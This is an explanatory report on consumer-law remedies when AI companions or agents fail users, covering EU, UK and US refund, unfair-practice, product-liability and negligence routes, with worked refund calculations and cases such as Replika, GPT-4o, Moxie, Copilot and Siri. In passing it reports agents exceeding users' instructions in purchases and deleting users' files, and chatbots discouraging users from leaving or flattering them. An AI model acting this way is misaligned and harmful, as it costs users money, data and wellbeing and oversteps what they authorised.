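# Consumer law remedies when an AI companion or agent fails the person relying on it

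## What can a person lose by relying on an AI companion or agent, and which laws respond?

Consumer law protects people who buy goods and services for their own use. It covers refunds for purchases that fall short, bans on misleading or pressuring buyers, and compensation for injuries that products cause. Most of these rules are older than the AI services that courts and regulators now apply them to. An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for continuing friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker designed it for that. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as booking travel, paying a bill or changing files.

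Many people now use AI companions and agents. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, cites a 2026 survey in which 1 in 10 adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 1 in 25 for companionship. Some people use dedicated apps such as Replika and Character.AI, while others use a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. On agents, the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes AI firms that have partnered with established retailers so that people can shop inside a chatbot.

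Two invented users show what can go wrong. Ana lives in an EU country and pays 15 euros a month for an AI companion. Ben lives in the United States and lets an AI agent book his travel. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for 1,400 dollars that he did not want.

### What the user can lose

The subscription price is usually the smallest loss and the easiest to count. Ana's 15 euros is close to real prices. The Congressional Research Service lists a companion for older people that starts at 14.90 dollars a month. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) gives Replika's price as 19.99 dollars a month or 299.99 for life. A lifetime subscriber has the most money at risk if the service closes early.

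An agent's mistakes can cost its user far more than the agent itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a law firm's analysis of shopping agents, gives inconvenient flights, the wrong hotel and the wrong handbag as everyday examples. Such mistakes can be hard to prove afterwards. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference, says a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Google has built a payment protocol that records the information each party to a purchase received, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) argues that this record doesn't help when the agent buys something the user never approved. If the user's instructions were vague, the user and the provider will end up arguing about what those instructions meant.

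An agent with access to a computer can also destroy files. In November 2025 Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted everything on the D drive of a photographer from Greece, according to the OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents. In February 2026 a venture capitalist alleged that Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork had deleted about 15 years of family photographs while tidying his wife's desktop. He later recovered them with Apple's help, according to the AI Incident Database. Family photographs have no market price, so damages would have been hard to set even if Anthropic had accepted blame.

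The most serious losses are psychological injury and death. News reports and lawsuits, some brought by families, have linked chatbots to several deaths by suicide and homicide in the United States. Studies reviewed by the Congressional Research Service associate prolonged use with dependence, isolation and, in some users, delusions. Other studies are more favourable, including one in which companions briefly relieved users' loneliness over a week. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from short studies or from the companies themselves. General findings would not settle a lawsuit, because a court has to decide what a particular system did to the person concerned.

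Ana could also lose the companion itself. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, and Replika's provider, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play from the app worldwide. De Freitas and colleagues found signs of mourning and worse mental health in users' later posts. They also asked active Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that these users expected to mourn their companion more than anything else they were asked about, including other technologies, except a beloved pet. The researchers do not claim that these users represent the general population.

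*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern across the industry. It lists 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a platform changed, restricted or withdrew a companion, including 11 withdrawals. For 19 of the events, the researchers analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, using unrelated forums to filter out background trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. However, these posts are not clinical diagnoses, and unless users had lost access altogether, the researchers counted an event only if users had visibly objected, which biases the sample towards changes that hurt. Half of the 30 events had a safety or regulatory reason, so a provider may cause this kind of loss while trying to prevent a worse one.

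### Whom the user can pursue

The obvious defendant is the provider, the firm that sells or offers the service to the user. The developer, which trained the underlying AI model, may be a separate firm. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists the defendants in one suit over a teenager's death: Character.AI's parent company, its two founders, and Google, whose technology the plaintiff says went into the app.

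A purchase also involves a merchant and a payment provider. The merchant, such as an airline, has Ben's money, but it has usually done nothing wrong if it had no reason to doubt the order. However, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer regulator, holds a retailer responsible for its own AI agent, according to Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert*, a guide from a British consumer organisation. Ben's bank or card issuer may owe him a refund if he did not authorise the payment, but it is unclear whether an agent's mistake makes a payment unauthorised, and the bank's terms on agents may weaken his claim.

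App stores matter mainly to companion users. A store often collects the subscription fee and can cut off access. Do and colleagues describe the companion app SpicyChat, which disappeared from Apple's App Store and later stopped working on iPhones that already had it, so its users had to move to the web version.

### The four legal routes

Contract law is the natural route to a refund. Normally only the parties to a contract can sue each other under it, so Ana can sue her provider but usually not a developer whose model the provider rents. She must show that the service fell short of the contract or of the standards that the law adds to every consumer contract. The EU term for this is non-conformity, which means that a digital service fails to match the contract or what a consumer may reasonably expect. She can then ask for a working service or a lower price. If the failure is more than minor,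 she can ask to end the contract and get her money back.

British law offers similar remedies. Coyle (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, lists those under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 as repair, repeat performance or a price reduction, and says they are often inadequate for large or irreversible transactions. Ben's ticket is one such transaction, because a second, correct booking would not return his 1,400 dollars. He needs damages, which in American contract law aim to put the claimant in the position he would have been in had the contract been properly performed. The provider's terms may limit those damages.

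Unfair-practice law governs how firms treat consumers, regardless of the contract's terms. In the United States, the main federal enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. An unfair practice is one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. One 2025 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that several chatbots discouraged users from leaving when they tried to say goodbye. The unfairness test does not require a false statement, so an enforcer could use it to challenge such a design.

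Every US state has a comparable statute, which its attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can enforce (Open Casebook, *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, 2025). Under the older law of fraud, a victim had to prove that the seller knowingly made a false statement in order to defraud, and that the victim relied on it. According to the Open Casebook, the newer statutes freed attorneys general from having to prove intent or reliance, and private claimants generally gained the same advantage later. However, *Consumer Protection in the States* (Carter, 2018), a survey of all fifty, found three states where even the attorney general had to prove that the business acted knowingly or intentionally.

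All the states in Carter's survey let consumers sue, though nine barred suits under certain key prohibitions or against certain industries. The amount a consumer can win varies. In Colorado, according to Justia's *Consumer Protection Laws*, a consumer may recover the actual loss or $500, whichever is greater, or three times the actual loss on clear and convincing evidence of bad faith, plus legal fees. If Ben lived there, he could recover $1,400, or $4,200 if he showed bad faith. But he would have to prove a deceptive practice, such as a false claim about what the agent would do without asking him. A mistake by the agent would not be enough. A companion user in Ana's position could face another obstacle in the 21 states that, by Carter's count, barred suits over intangible injuries such as invasion of privacy. Grief for a chatbot may well count as such an injury. The EU and the UK also ban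 misleading and aggressive practices.

Under US product liability law, an injured person, or the family after a death, can recover damages by proving that a commercially sold product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes this as strict liability, meaning the maker pays for harm from a defect even if nobody proves that it was careless. A design defect is a danger built into every copy of a product. Plaintiffs have alleged, for example, that a chatbot had no age check. Claimants can also sue the maker of a defective component, so a model's developer may become a defendant.

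American courts disagree about whether software is a product. Many have treated it as a service or as the expression of ideas, to which strict liability does not apply. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes a revised EU directive that treats software and AI systems as products and that member states must write into national law by December 2026. In the UK, Coyle notes, strict liability remains largely confined to physical goods. These laws would do little for Ben because his 1,400 dollars is a pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. The EU directive excludes such losses, and American product liability law generally does too.

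Negligence is the claim that someone was careless. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*, a court asks whether the defendant owed a duty of care to a foreseeable claimant, whether it breached that duty, and whether damage followed. For human services, courts often take the standard of care from a profession such as medicine or law. Companions belong to no profession, so a claimant has to argue from what a reasonable provider would have tested, known or prevented. The injured person or the estate can sue, usually for damages. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that such claims will depend on causation and heavily on the facts of each case. A death rarely has one cause, and a provider will point to the others. Negligence also seldom covers a purely financial loss like Ben's.

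### Private suits and public enforcement

In a private suit, the person harmed sues over their own loss. To sue under a statute, they need a private right of action, which lets them sue without waiting for a regulator. The FTC Act contains no such right, and *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced* states that private litigants cannot enforce it. Ben can complain to the FTC, but he would need his state's statute to sue over a deceptive practice himself.

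In public enforcement, a regulator or attorney general acts on behalf of consumers as a group. Officials can demand documents before suing, which most private claimants cannot do. They can seek an injunction, which is a court order to stop or change a practice, and civil penalties, which most states set between 1,000 and 50,000 dollars, according to Carter. Penalties normally go to the government. Money for consumers, called redress, is a separate remedy that is hard for the FTC to get. Unless a firm has broken a specific rule, a specific statute or an earlier order, the agency must prove its case in an administrative proceeding and issue an order before it can seek redress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022) explains. Even if the FTC won against Ben's provider, Ben might not recover his 1,400 dollars.

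Public enforcement matters more when individual losses are small. Ana pays 180 euros a year, less than a lawyer would charge to look at her case, but a regulator can add up the losses of every subscriber. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that attorneys general might investigate agents' mistakes as unfair or deceptive practices if the mistakes were frequent or severe enough. Public officials can also combine several legal claims in one case. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Rinkerman, the complaint combines claims under the state's unfair-practice statute with negligence and strict liability, and the state is seeking damages as well as an injunction.

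### Which route may cover which loss

The entries below give the general position in the three jurisdictions. "Possible" means that the route can cover this kind of loss, but the claimant still has to prove everything else the claim requires.

| Loss | Contract | Unfair-practice law | Product liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription price (Ana's 15 euros a month) | Yes, if the service fell short: refund or lower price | Possible, if the provider misled or pressured the user into paying | No | Rarely |
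| Money lost through an agent's act (Ben's 1,400 dollars) | Possible, within the limits of the provider's terms | Possible, if the provider misled the user about the agent | No, as pure economic loss | Rarely |
| Lost data | Possible, but the value is hard to prove | Possible, if the provider misled the user about the risk | In the EU, for data not used for work; doubtful in the US and UK | Uncertain, since courts may not treat data as property |
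| Psychological injury or death | Seldom the main route | Possible, mostly through public enforcement | Possible, where software counts as a product | Possible, if carelessness caused the harm |
| Loss of a companion | Refund for the lost service, seldom anything for grief | Possible, if the provider misled users about what would last | Only if the loss causes a recognised psychological injury and a defect is to blame | Only if the loss causes a recognised psychological injury and carelessness is to blame |

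## When can a user get a refund because an AI service fails, changes or shuts down?

A consumer's right to a refund depends on what the provider promised, what else the law requires and how far the service fell short. The EU has detailed rules on this for digital services. British law often produces similar results through different rules, while American law leaves much more to the provider's terms. Legislators did not write these rules with AI companions in mind, so applying them to a chatbot takes some interpretation.

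### The EU rules on faulty digital services

The main EU law is *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), which has applied since January 2022. It covers digital content, such as an e-book, and digital services, which let a consumer create, process, store or access data in digital form. Its recitals, the explanatory notes before the rules, list software that runs on the provider's servers, as Ana's companion does. The directive excludes healthcare, financial services and contracts mainly for professional advice, but it covers health apps that people can get without a prescription. A companion sold for emotional wellbeing would therefore normally be covered.

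The directive may also protect users who pay no money. It applies when a consumer provides personal data, unless the provider uses the data only to supply the service or to meet a legal duty. A provider that trains its models on users' conversations uses the data for another purpose, so its free users are probably protected. They have no price to reduce, but they can ask for a repair and can end the contract even over a minor fault.

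To conform, the service must first match the contract (the "subjective requirements"). It must fit its description, have the agreed features and quality, and receive the agreed updates. It must also suit any special purpose that the consumer mentioned and the provider accepted. If Ana's plan promises a companion that remembers earlier conversations, a companion that forgets them doesn't conform.

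The objective requirements apply even if the contract sets very low standards. The service must be fit for the normal purposes of such services. Its quality, continuity and security must be normal for its type and meet what a consumer can reasonably expect. Advertising and other public statements, including those by firms further up the supply chain, help set those expectations. A developer's claims about its model could therefore count against a provider that rents the model, unless, for example, the provider could not reasonably have known of them. The paid service must also match any free trial.

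Providers can rarely avoid these requirements through small print. To depart from them, a provider must tell the consumer before the sale which specific characteristic falls below the normal standard, and the consumer must accept this expressly and separately, for instance by ticking a box. A general warning in the terms that AI makes mistakes would not be enough, although it might lower what a consumer can reasonably expect.

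A subscription service must conform for as long as the contract runs. The provider must supply the updates needed for this, including security updates, and a defective update can itself be a non-conformity. An outage can also be a non-conformity if it is more than negligible or keeps happening.

The rules on proof favour the consumer. Ana must show that the service does not conform, but not when the fault arose. If the provider disputes her claim, it must prove that the service conformed during the contract. The European Union justifies this rule on the ground that a provider knows its own system better than a customer does. Ana must help check whether her own phone or connection caused the problem, but only by the least intrusive technical means available.

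Ana usually has to give the provider a chance to repair the service before she can demand her money back. The repair must be free, take no longer than is reasonable and cause her no significant inconvenience. She can get a price reduction or end the contract if repair is impossible or disproportionately expensive, if the provider refuses or takes too long, or if the fault comes back. She can also skip the repair stage if the fault is very serious. The directive's example is antivirus software that itself contains a virus. A paying consumer can't end the contract over a minor fault, but the provider has to prove that the fault is minor. Any refund is due within 14 days of the consumer's request.

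### What Ana would get back

A price reduction has to be proportional to the loss of value. If P is the price for the affected period, V the value of the service as promised and A its value as supplied, the reduction is P × (1 − A/V).

Suppose Ana pays 180 euros in advance for a year of an AI companion, starting on 1 January. On 1 March an update breaks the companion's memory. She complains the same day, but the memory is still broken at the end of May. Suppose a companion without a memory is worth 60% of one with it. Ana paid 45 euros for the three affected months, so her price reduction is 45 × (1 − 0.6) = 18 euros. If she ends the contract on 31 May instead, she gets back the full price of the three affected months and the seven remaining months. The table compares the two choices and assumes that, if she stays, the provider repairs the memory on 1 June.

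| Period | Price paid | Refund if Ana stays | Refund if Ana ends the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February, working | €30 | €0 | €0 |
| March to May, memory broken | €45 | €18 | €45 |
| June to December | €105 | €0 | €105 |
| Total | €180 | €18 | €150 |

The 60% is the weakest part of this calculation because the directive contains no method for valuing a companion that has lost its memory. Ana and the provider would have to agree on a figure or leave a court to estimate one. The users most attached to a companion are probably the least willing to leave, so they would tend to recover the lower amount, which here is 18 euros instead of 45 for the same three months.

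### Changes that the provider makes on purpose

Providers also change their services deliberately. Under European Union rules, a provider can make a change beyond what is needed to keep the service in conformity only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason. The change must cost the consumer nothing, and the provider must explain it clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the provider must also give reasonable notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email.

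The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later, and get a refund for any unused months. This right does not apply if the provider lets the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost and the old version still conforms.

If a provider ignores these conditions and the changed service does not conform, the consumer has the ordinary remedies, starting with repair. Repair could mean bringing back the old companion, but the directive allows a provider to refuse a repair that costs too much, and a provider would probably argue that running an old model for a few users does. The user could then seek a price reduction or a refund.

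### Cancelling within 14 days

A user who changes their mind soon after buying may be able to get a refund even if the service has no fault. Under a separate EU law, the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a consumer who buys online can generally withdraw from the contract within 14 days without giving a reason. If the provider does not tell the consumer about this right, the right lasts up to 12 months longer. Since June 2026, providers that sell through a website or app have had to offer a withdrawal button or something similar.

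The exceptions to the right to withdraw depend on what the consumer bought. A consumer who buys digital content, such as a downloaded film, loses the right once supply begins if they expressly agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged that they would lose it. With a digital service, the consumer can normally still withdraw after starting to use it, but has to pay for the days used if they asked for an immediate start. A companion that responds to each message looks more like a service, and EU legislators have advised applying the service rules in cases of doubt. Under those rules, if Ana withdrew 10 days into a 30-day month, she would pay 5 of her 15 euros and get 10 back.

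A free trial can use up the 14-day withdrawal period. In a 2023 judgment on the tutoring platform Sofatutor, the EU's Court of Justice held that a consumer has only one right of withdrawal when a free trial turns into a paid subscription, unless the provider did not make clear at the start that the consumer would later have to pay. The provider of an AI companion with a two-week trial could therefore start charging on the day the right expires.

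Britain will soon give subscribers more chances to cancel and get a refund. It is keeping its existing 14-day cooling-off period for new subscriptions, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Consumers will still be able to waive that right for digital content, which RPC's *UK Government responds to consultation on new subscription contracts regime* describes as consistent with EU standards. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 adds further cooling-off periods, for example after an introductory offer ends. Reed Smith's *Enforcement delay and waiver dismay* explains that consumers cannot waive these rights and that anyone who cancels gets a proportionate refund. Businesses warned that customers would binge on a service and then cancel, but the government was not persuaded. The new rules start in January 2027, earlier than businesses had expected, according to TLT's *DMCC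 Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM*.

### What counts as a fault when the answers vary

A single bad reply is weak evidence of non-conformity, because even a good AI companion sometimes forgets a name or invents a shared memory. Faults can also be harder to reproduce than in conventional software, since a companion may answer the same question differently each time. The EU test is what is normal for services of the same type. For a chatbot, the most sensible reading is that it should not fail much more often than comparable services.

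A user could argue that a companion is faulty by comparing its failure rate with that of similar companions. Suppose that comparable companions forget the user's name in 2% of conversations, and that Ana's companion forgot hers in 5 out of 50. If each conversation is independent, a normal companion would fail at least that often in only about 1 of every 300 sets of 50 conversations, so Ana's result would be good evidence of a fault. But Ana is unlikely to know the normal rate, because providers hold most of the data. Her conversations also may not be independent, since one damaged memory record could cause several failures.

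Outages, missing features, deleted histories and withdrawn models are much easier to prove than some other faults because they leave clear traces and don't depend on sampling. A user can save dated screenshots, the advertisement and plan description from the day of purchase, and every complaint to the provider. EU and UK data protection law also lets users request a copy of their personal data, which would normally include their conversations. This evidence matters because the provider may have replaced the model by the time anyone examines the complaint, and nobody outside the company could then test the old one.

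If every AI companion on the market flatters its users, then flattery is arguably normal, and a user who compares one companion with the others would struggle to call it a fault. The user would do better to point to a promise that the provider broke. The user could also show that the flattery breaches another law, because the European Union's test of fitness takes existing law and technical standards into account.

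### The United Kingdom

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has separate rules for digital content and for services. Digital content must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described, even if the trader was careful. A service provider must use reasonable care and skill. What the provider tells a consumer about the service can also become binding if the consumer relied on it.

A claim about a chatbot could depend on whether the chatbot counts as digital content or a service. A downloaded app is digital content, but a companion that generates its replies on the provider's servers might be digital content, a service or a mixture. If a court treated it as a service, the user would have to show not only that the companion performed badly, but also that the provider was careless or broke a specific promise.

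For faulty digital content, the consumer can ask for repair or replacement and then for a price reduction of up to the full price. If a fault appears within six months, the law presumes it was there from the start. Unlike in the EU, a consumer can't end the contract merely because digital content is of poor quality, although a full price reduction may have much the same effect. For a poor service, the consumer can ask the provider to perform it again and then ask for a price reduction. A provider's terms cannot remove these basic rights.

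The British rules are weaker than the EU's in two other respects. The quality standards for digital content generally protect people who paid money, so a user who provided only data has less protection. The Act also lets a provider modify digital content if the contract allows it and the result still meets the required standards, but users have no equivalent of the EU's 30-day right to leave. The Act does require a trader to repair the damage or pay compensation if its digital content harms a consumer's device or other digital content because the trader did not take reasonable care.

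### The United States

American users start from a much weaker position. Every state except Louisiana has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods. Under Article 2, a sale includes implied warranties, which are promises the seller makes without stating them. Goods from a merchant must be fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows the buyer has a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgement, the goods must suit that purpose too.

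These warranties may not cover an AI subscription, because Article 2 applies to goods, meaning movable things. Courts have often treated software as goods when the customer received a copy, for example on a disc. When the customer only gets access to software on the provider's servers, courts are more likely to treat it as a service. A companion subscription looks like a service under this approach.

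Where implied warranties apply, a seller can usually exclude them by selling the product "as is", and AI providers' terms commonly include those words. Some states restrict "as is" sales to consumers, and the federal Magnuson–Moss Warranty Act of 1975 prevents a seller that gives a written warranty from disclaiming the implied ones. But the Act covers only tangible products, so it is more likely to help the owner of a companion robot than the user of an app.

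Specific promises are harder to disclaim. If a provider advertises that a companion remembers every conversation, a buyer can argue that this became an express warranty or an ordinary term of the contract. A buyer who sued over an advertisement that the companion "really cares" would probably lose, because courts tend to treat vague praise as sales talk that creates no obligation.

The United States has no general right to cancel an online purchase within a set number of days, but rules on automatic renewal give subscribers some protection. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 federal law, requires an online seller to disclose the main terms of a renewing subscription, get the customer's informed consent before charging and offer a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC adopted a broader "click to cancel" rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025.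 California requires a seller to give notice of a price rise between 7 and 30 days before it takes effect. These laws can help a user recover charges they never agreed to, but they don't help someone who agreed to pay and then got a poor service.

### The disputes over Copilot and Siri

Two large disputes show roughly what consumers can recover in practice. Both concern how a company sold an AI feature, not how well the AI performed.

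The dispute over Copilot began in Australia, where Microsoft added the AI assistant to its Microsoft 365 plans for home users, which include Word and Excel, in October 2024. The annual price of the Personal plan rose from 109 to 159 Australian dollars, and that of the Family plan from 139 to 179. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft a year later. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but customers saw it only after they had begun to cancel.

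According to Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Microsoft Corporation & Anor*, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft falsely told customers that they had to accept Copilot, that they had to pay more, and that they had no other option. A court can test all three statements against Microsoft's emails and its cancellation page. The ACCC built its case partly on consumer reports and Reddit discussions, and it learned from customers that the Classic plan appeared during cancellation.

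InDaily's *Microsoft apologises, offers refunds to nearly 3 million Aussies* (2025) reported that Microsoft apologised and offered refunds ten days after the lawsuit began. Subscribers who moved to the Classic plan by 31 December 2025 could get back the difference in price since their renewal, which is 50 Australian dollars for a full year of the Personal plan. Subscribers who stayed on the Copilot plan did not qualify. If all 2.7 million customers had paid the higher price for one year, the extra charges would have totalled between 108 million and 135 million Australian dollars.

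The refund offer came before any court ruling, and the ACCC still wants the penalties, injunction and customer compensation it had asked for. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greater of 50 million Australian dollars and three times the benefit Microsoft gained. If a court can't determine the benefit, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach replaces the three-times-benefit figure.

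The UK regulator, the CMA, opened its own investigation on 27 July 2026 into whether Microsoft gave customers clear information about their options before renewal. It has made no finding and expects to give an update by the end of the year, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026). The Personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot, £25 more than without it, according to Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026).

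In 2024 Apple advertised new AI features for Siri, its voice assistant, alongside its latest iPhones, but the features were not ready when the phones went on sale. Peter Landsheft sued in California in March 2025 on behalf of buyers, alleging that they had paid too much. Apple agreed to pay $250 million, without admitting wrongdoing, in a *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) dated 5 May.

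According to *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026), the settlement covers certain iPhones that people bought in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. The starting payment is $25 per phone, which can rise to $95 or fall, depending on how many people claim by 21 December 2026. The buyers' lawyers expect claimants to receive at least $61.06, the amount by which their experts think each buyer overpaid. The court gave preliminary approval in July 2026 and will hold its final hearing on 24 February 2027, so nobody will be paid before then.

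Payments of that size are possible only because most buyers will not claim. The 250 million dollar settlement covers about 37 million phones, so if every owner claimed, each phone would bring less than 7 dollars, even before lawyers' fees. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI marketing gets ahead of AI engineering* (2026) puts the total alleged overcharge at about 2.26 billion dollars. The settlement is about 11% of that, but it is still a substantial cost to Apple for advertising a feature too early.

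An EU buyer could have made a more direct argument, because under EU law advertising helps determine what a product must do. Siri comes as part of a phone, so the claim would fall under a companion law on the sale of goods, Directive (EU) 2019/771. The buyer could ask the seller for the missing feature or a lower price without showing that Apple meant to mislead anyone.

### Companions that change or disappear

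Replika is the best-studied case of a provider changing an AI companion. Its provider, Luka, had advertised the app's romantic and sexual side, but removed erotic role-play in February 2023. In March it restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February, but not for newer users.

De Freitas and colleagues compared posts in a Replika forum on Reddit from before and after the removal, then ran experiments to test their explanation. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else. The stronger that feeling was, the more they mourned and the less they valued the new version. The forum posts came from people who chose to write about the change, so they can't show how common the reaction was among all Replika users. But they suggest that some subscribers lost much more than one feature.

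A paying user in the EU would have had a reasonable claim under the current rules, because advertising had led users to expect the feature and removing it clearly made the service worse for those who used it. Luka could have cited the Italian data protection authority's order as its reason, but that order did not require it to remove the feature worldwide. Even if the claim had succeeded, a monthly subscriber would have recovered only a few weeks' or months' fees.

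A lifetime subscriber would have had more money at stake, and the refund would have been harder to calculate. The European Union's directive entitles someone who ends a contract to the price paid for the remaining period, but it has no formula for a contract without an end date. A user who left a $299.99 lifetime plan after two years would get back about $240 if a court assumed the plan would last ten years, or about $150 if it assumed four.

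In August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many users found unusually warm. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI restored it for them within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that share could be hundreds of thousands of people.

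These users would have trouble showing that OpenAI broke a contract. A ChatGPT subscription gives access to a changing selection of models, and the replacements were more capable at most tasks. In the EU, a user could argue that losing GPT-4o made the service worse for them, and that 15 days was too little notice after Altman's promise. But the directive's test for harm is objective, based on the nature and main features of the service, so a court might give little weight to one user's bond with one model. A user who won could leave and recover the unused part of the subscription, though those on monthly plans could have cancelled anyway.

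Customers lost more money when the American company Embodied, the maker of Moxie, closed. Moxie was a robot that talked with children and helped them practise social skills. It cost about 800 dollars and relied on AI models running on remote servers. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because an investment had fallen through. It warned that the robots would stop working and that most buyers would get no refund. Embodied later released software that let owners run a version of Moxie from their own computers, but this required some technical skill.

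The robot's owners probably had good legal claims, since a robot sold for conversation is not fit for its purpose if it can't talk. But they had nobody with money to claim against. EU law would have helped parents who had bought the robot from a solvent retailer, because the directive on the sale of goods makes the seller of a connected device responsible for its digital services for at least two years. Those who had bought directly from Embodied would still have had to claim alongside its many other creditors.

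### Why a refund rarely covers the attachment

Refund rules start from the price because both sides agreed to it. Grief has no agreed price, so a user who wants compensation for it must claim damages. The European Union's directive recognises a right to damages but leaves the details to national law, which is often restrictive. In Germany, for example, a claimant can get money for non-financial harm only where a statute provides for it, such as after an injury to health. Ordinary sadness at losing an AI companion would not qualify, though a diagnosed illness might.

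English courts do not usually award damages for distress after a breach of contract, but they may do so if an important purpose of the contract was pleasure or peace of mind. In *Jarvis v Swans Tours*, in the early 1970s, the Court of Appeal awarded £125 for a disappointing ski holiday, about twice the price of the trip. In *Farley v Skinner* (2001), a house buyer received £10,000 because a surveyor had failed to warn him about aircraft noise. A user of an AI companion could argue that comfort was the whole purpose of the subscription. The provider might reply that it sold access to software and never promised that a particular personality would last.

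American courts apply a similar exception. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, allows damages for emotional disturbance if the breach also caused bodily harm, or if serious distress was a particularly likely result of this kind of breach. Funeral contracts are a standard example of the second case. A provider that markets its product as a loving partner should expect users to grieve for it. But the provider will usually try to exclude such damages in its terms, and the user would still have to show that changing the companion was a breach.

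Making providers pay for grief could also discourage safety changes. Do and colleagues found that providers often change companions for safety or regulatory reasons. If every change to a popular companion led to claims for distress, a provider might leave a harmful feature in place. Limiting damages to broken promises and inadequate notice would reduce this risk, because a provider could still make a safety change if it had reserved the right to do so and warned its users.

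An attached user usually wants the companion itself. When a contract ends, the European Union's Digital Content Directive lets consumers retrieve some of the content they created, but not content that is useful only within the service or relates only to their use of it. Data protection law is more helpful because it entitles users to a copy of their personal data, including most of what they told the companion. They could load those conversations into another chatbot and try to recreate the character, but they have no right to the original model, so the result might not feel like the same companion.

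## Who pays when an agent spends or loses the user's money?

When an AI agent buys the wrong thing, the user usually bears the loss first. Contract law normally treats the purchase as the user's own, and payment law often treats the payment as authorised. The user then has to recover the money from the agent's provider or hope that the seller or card issuer will return it. Ben would face each of these problems in turn with his 1,400-dollar ticket.

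### Does the agent's purchase bind the user?

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every U.S. state except New York has adopted, covers part of this question. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program, or other automated means, that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms. Ben's agent and an airline's booking system could therefore make a valid contract while Ben was asleep.

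The Act attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act. Under its official commentary, the program is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results. Ben might reply that he never authorised this ticket. That argument sometimes works with a human agent, who cannot bind the principal by exceeding their authority unless the principal made them appear authorised. But software is not a legal agent under American agency law, so a court could apply this rule only by analogy. Even then, an AI agent with Ben's card number and passenger details would probably look authorised to an airline.

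Section 10 lets an individual undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with a seller's automated system and the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The buyer must promptly tell the seller about the error, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms. Ben would struggle to use it because the section covers an individual's errors, and here the software made the error. Most airline websites also show a summary before payment, which is a chance to correct the order even if only a program reads it.

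That leaves the ordinary law of mistake. A court may cancel a contract over one party's serious mistake if the other party caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. The mistaken party must also not have taken on the risk of the mistake. An airline has no reason to suspect a mistake when an agent buys one ordinary ticket, but it should notice if the agent buys 40 seats for the same passenger.

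The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) included a similar rule in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The model law normally attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An optional article prevents the other party from relying on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. The article would help the buyer of 40 seats but probably not Ben. It has no force until a country enacts it.

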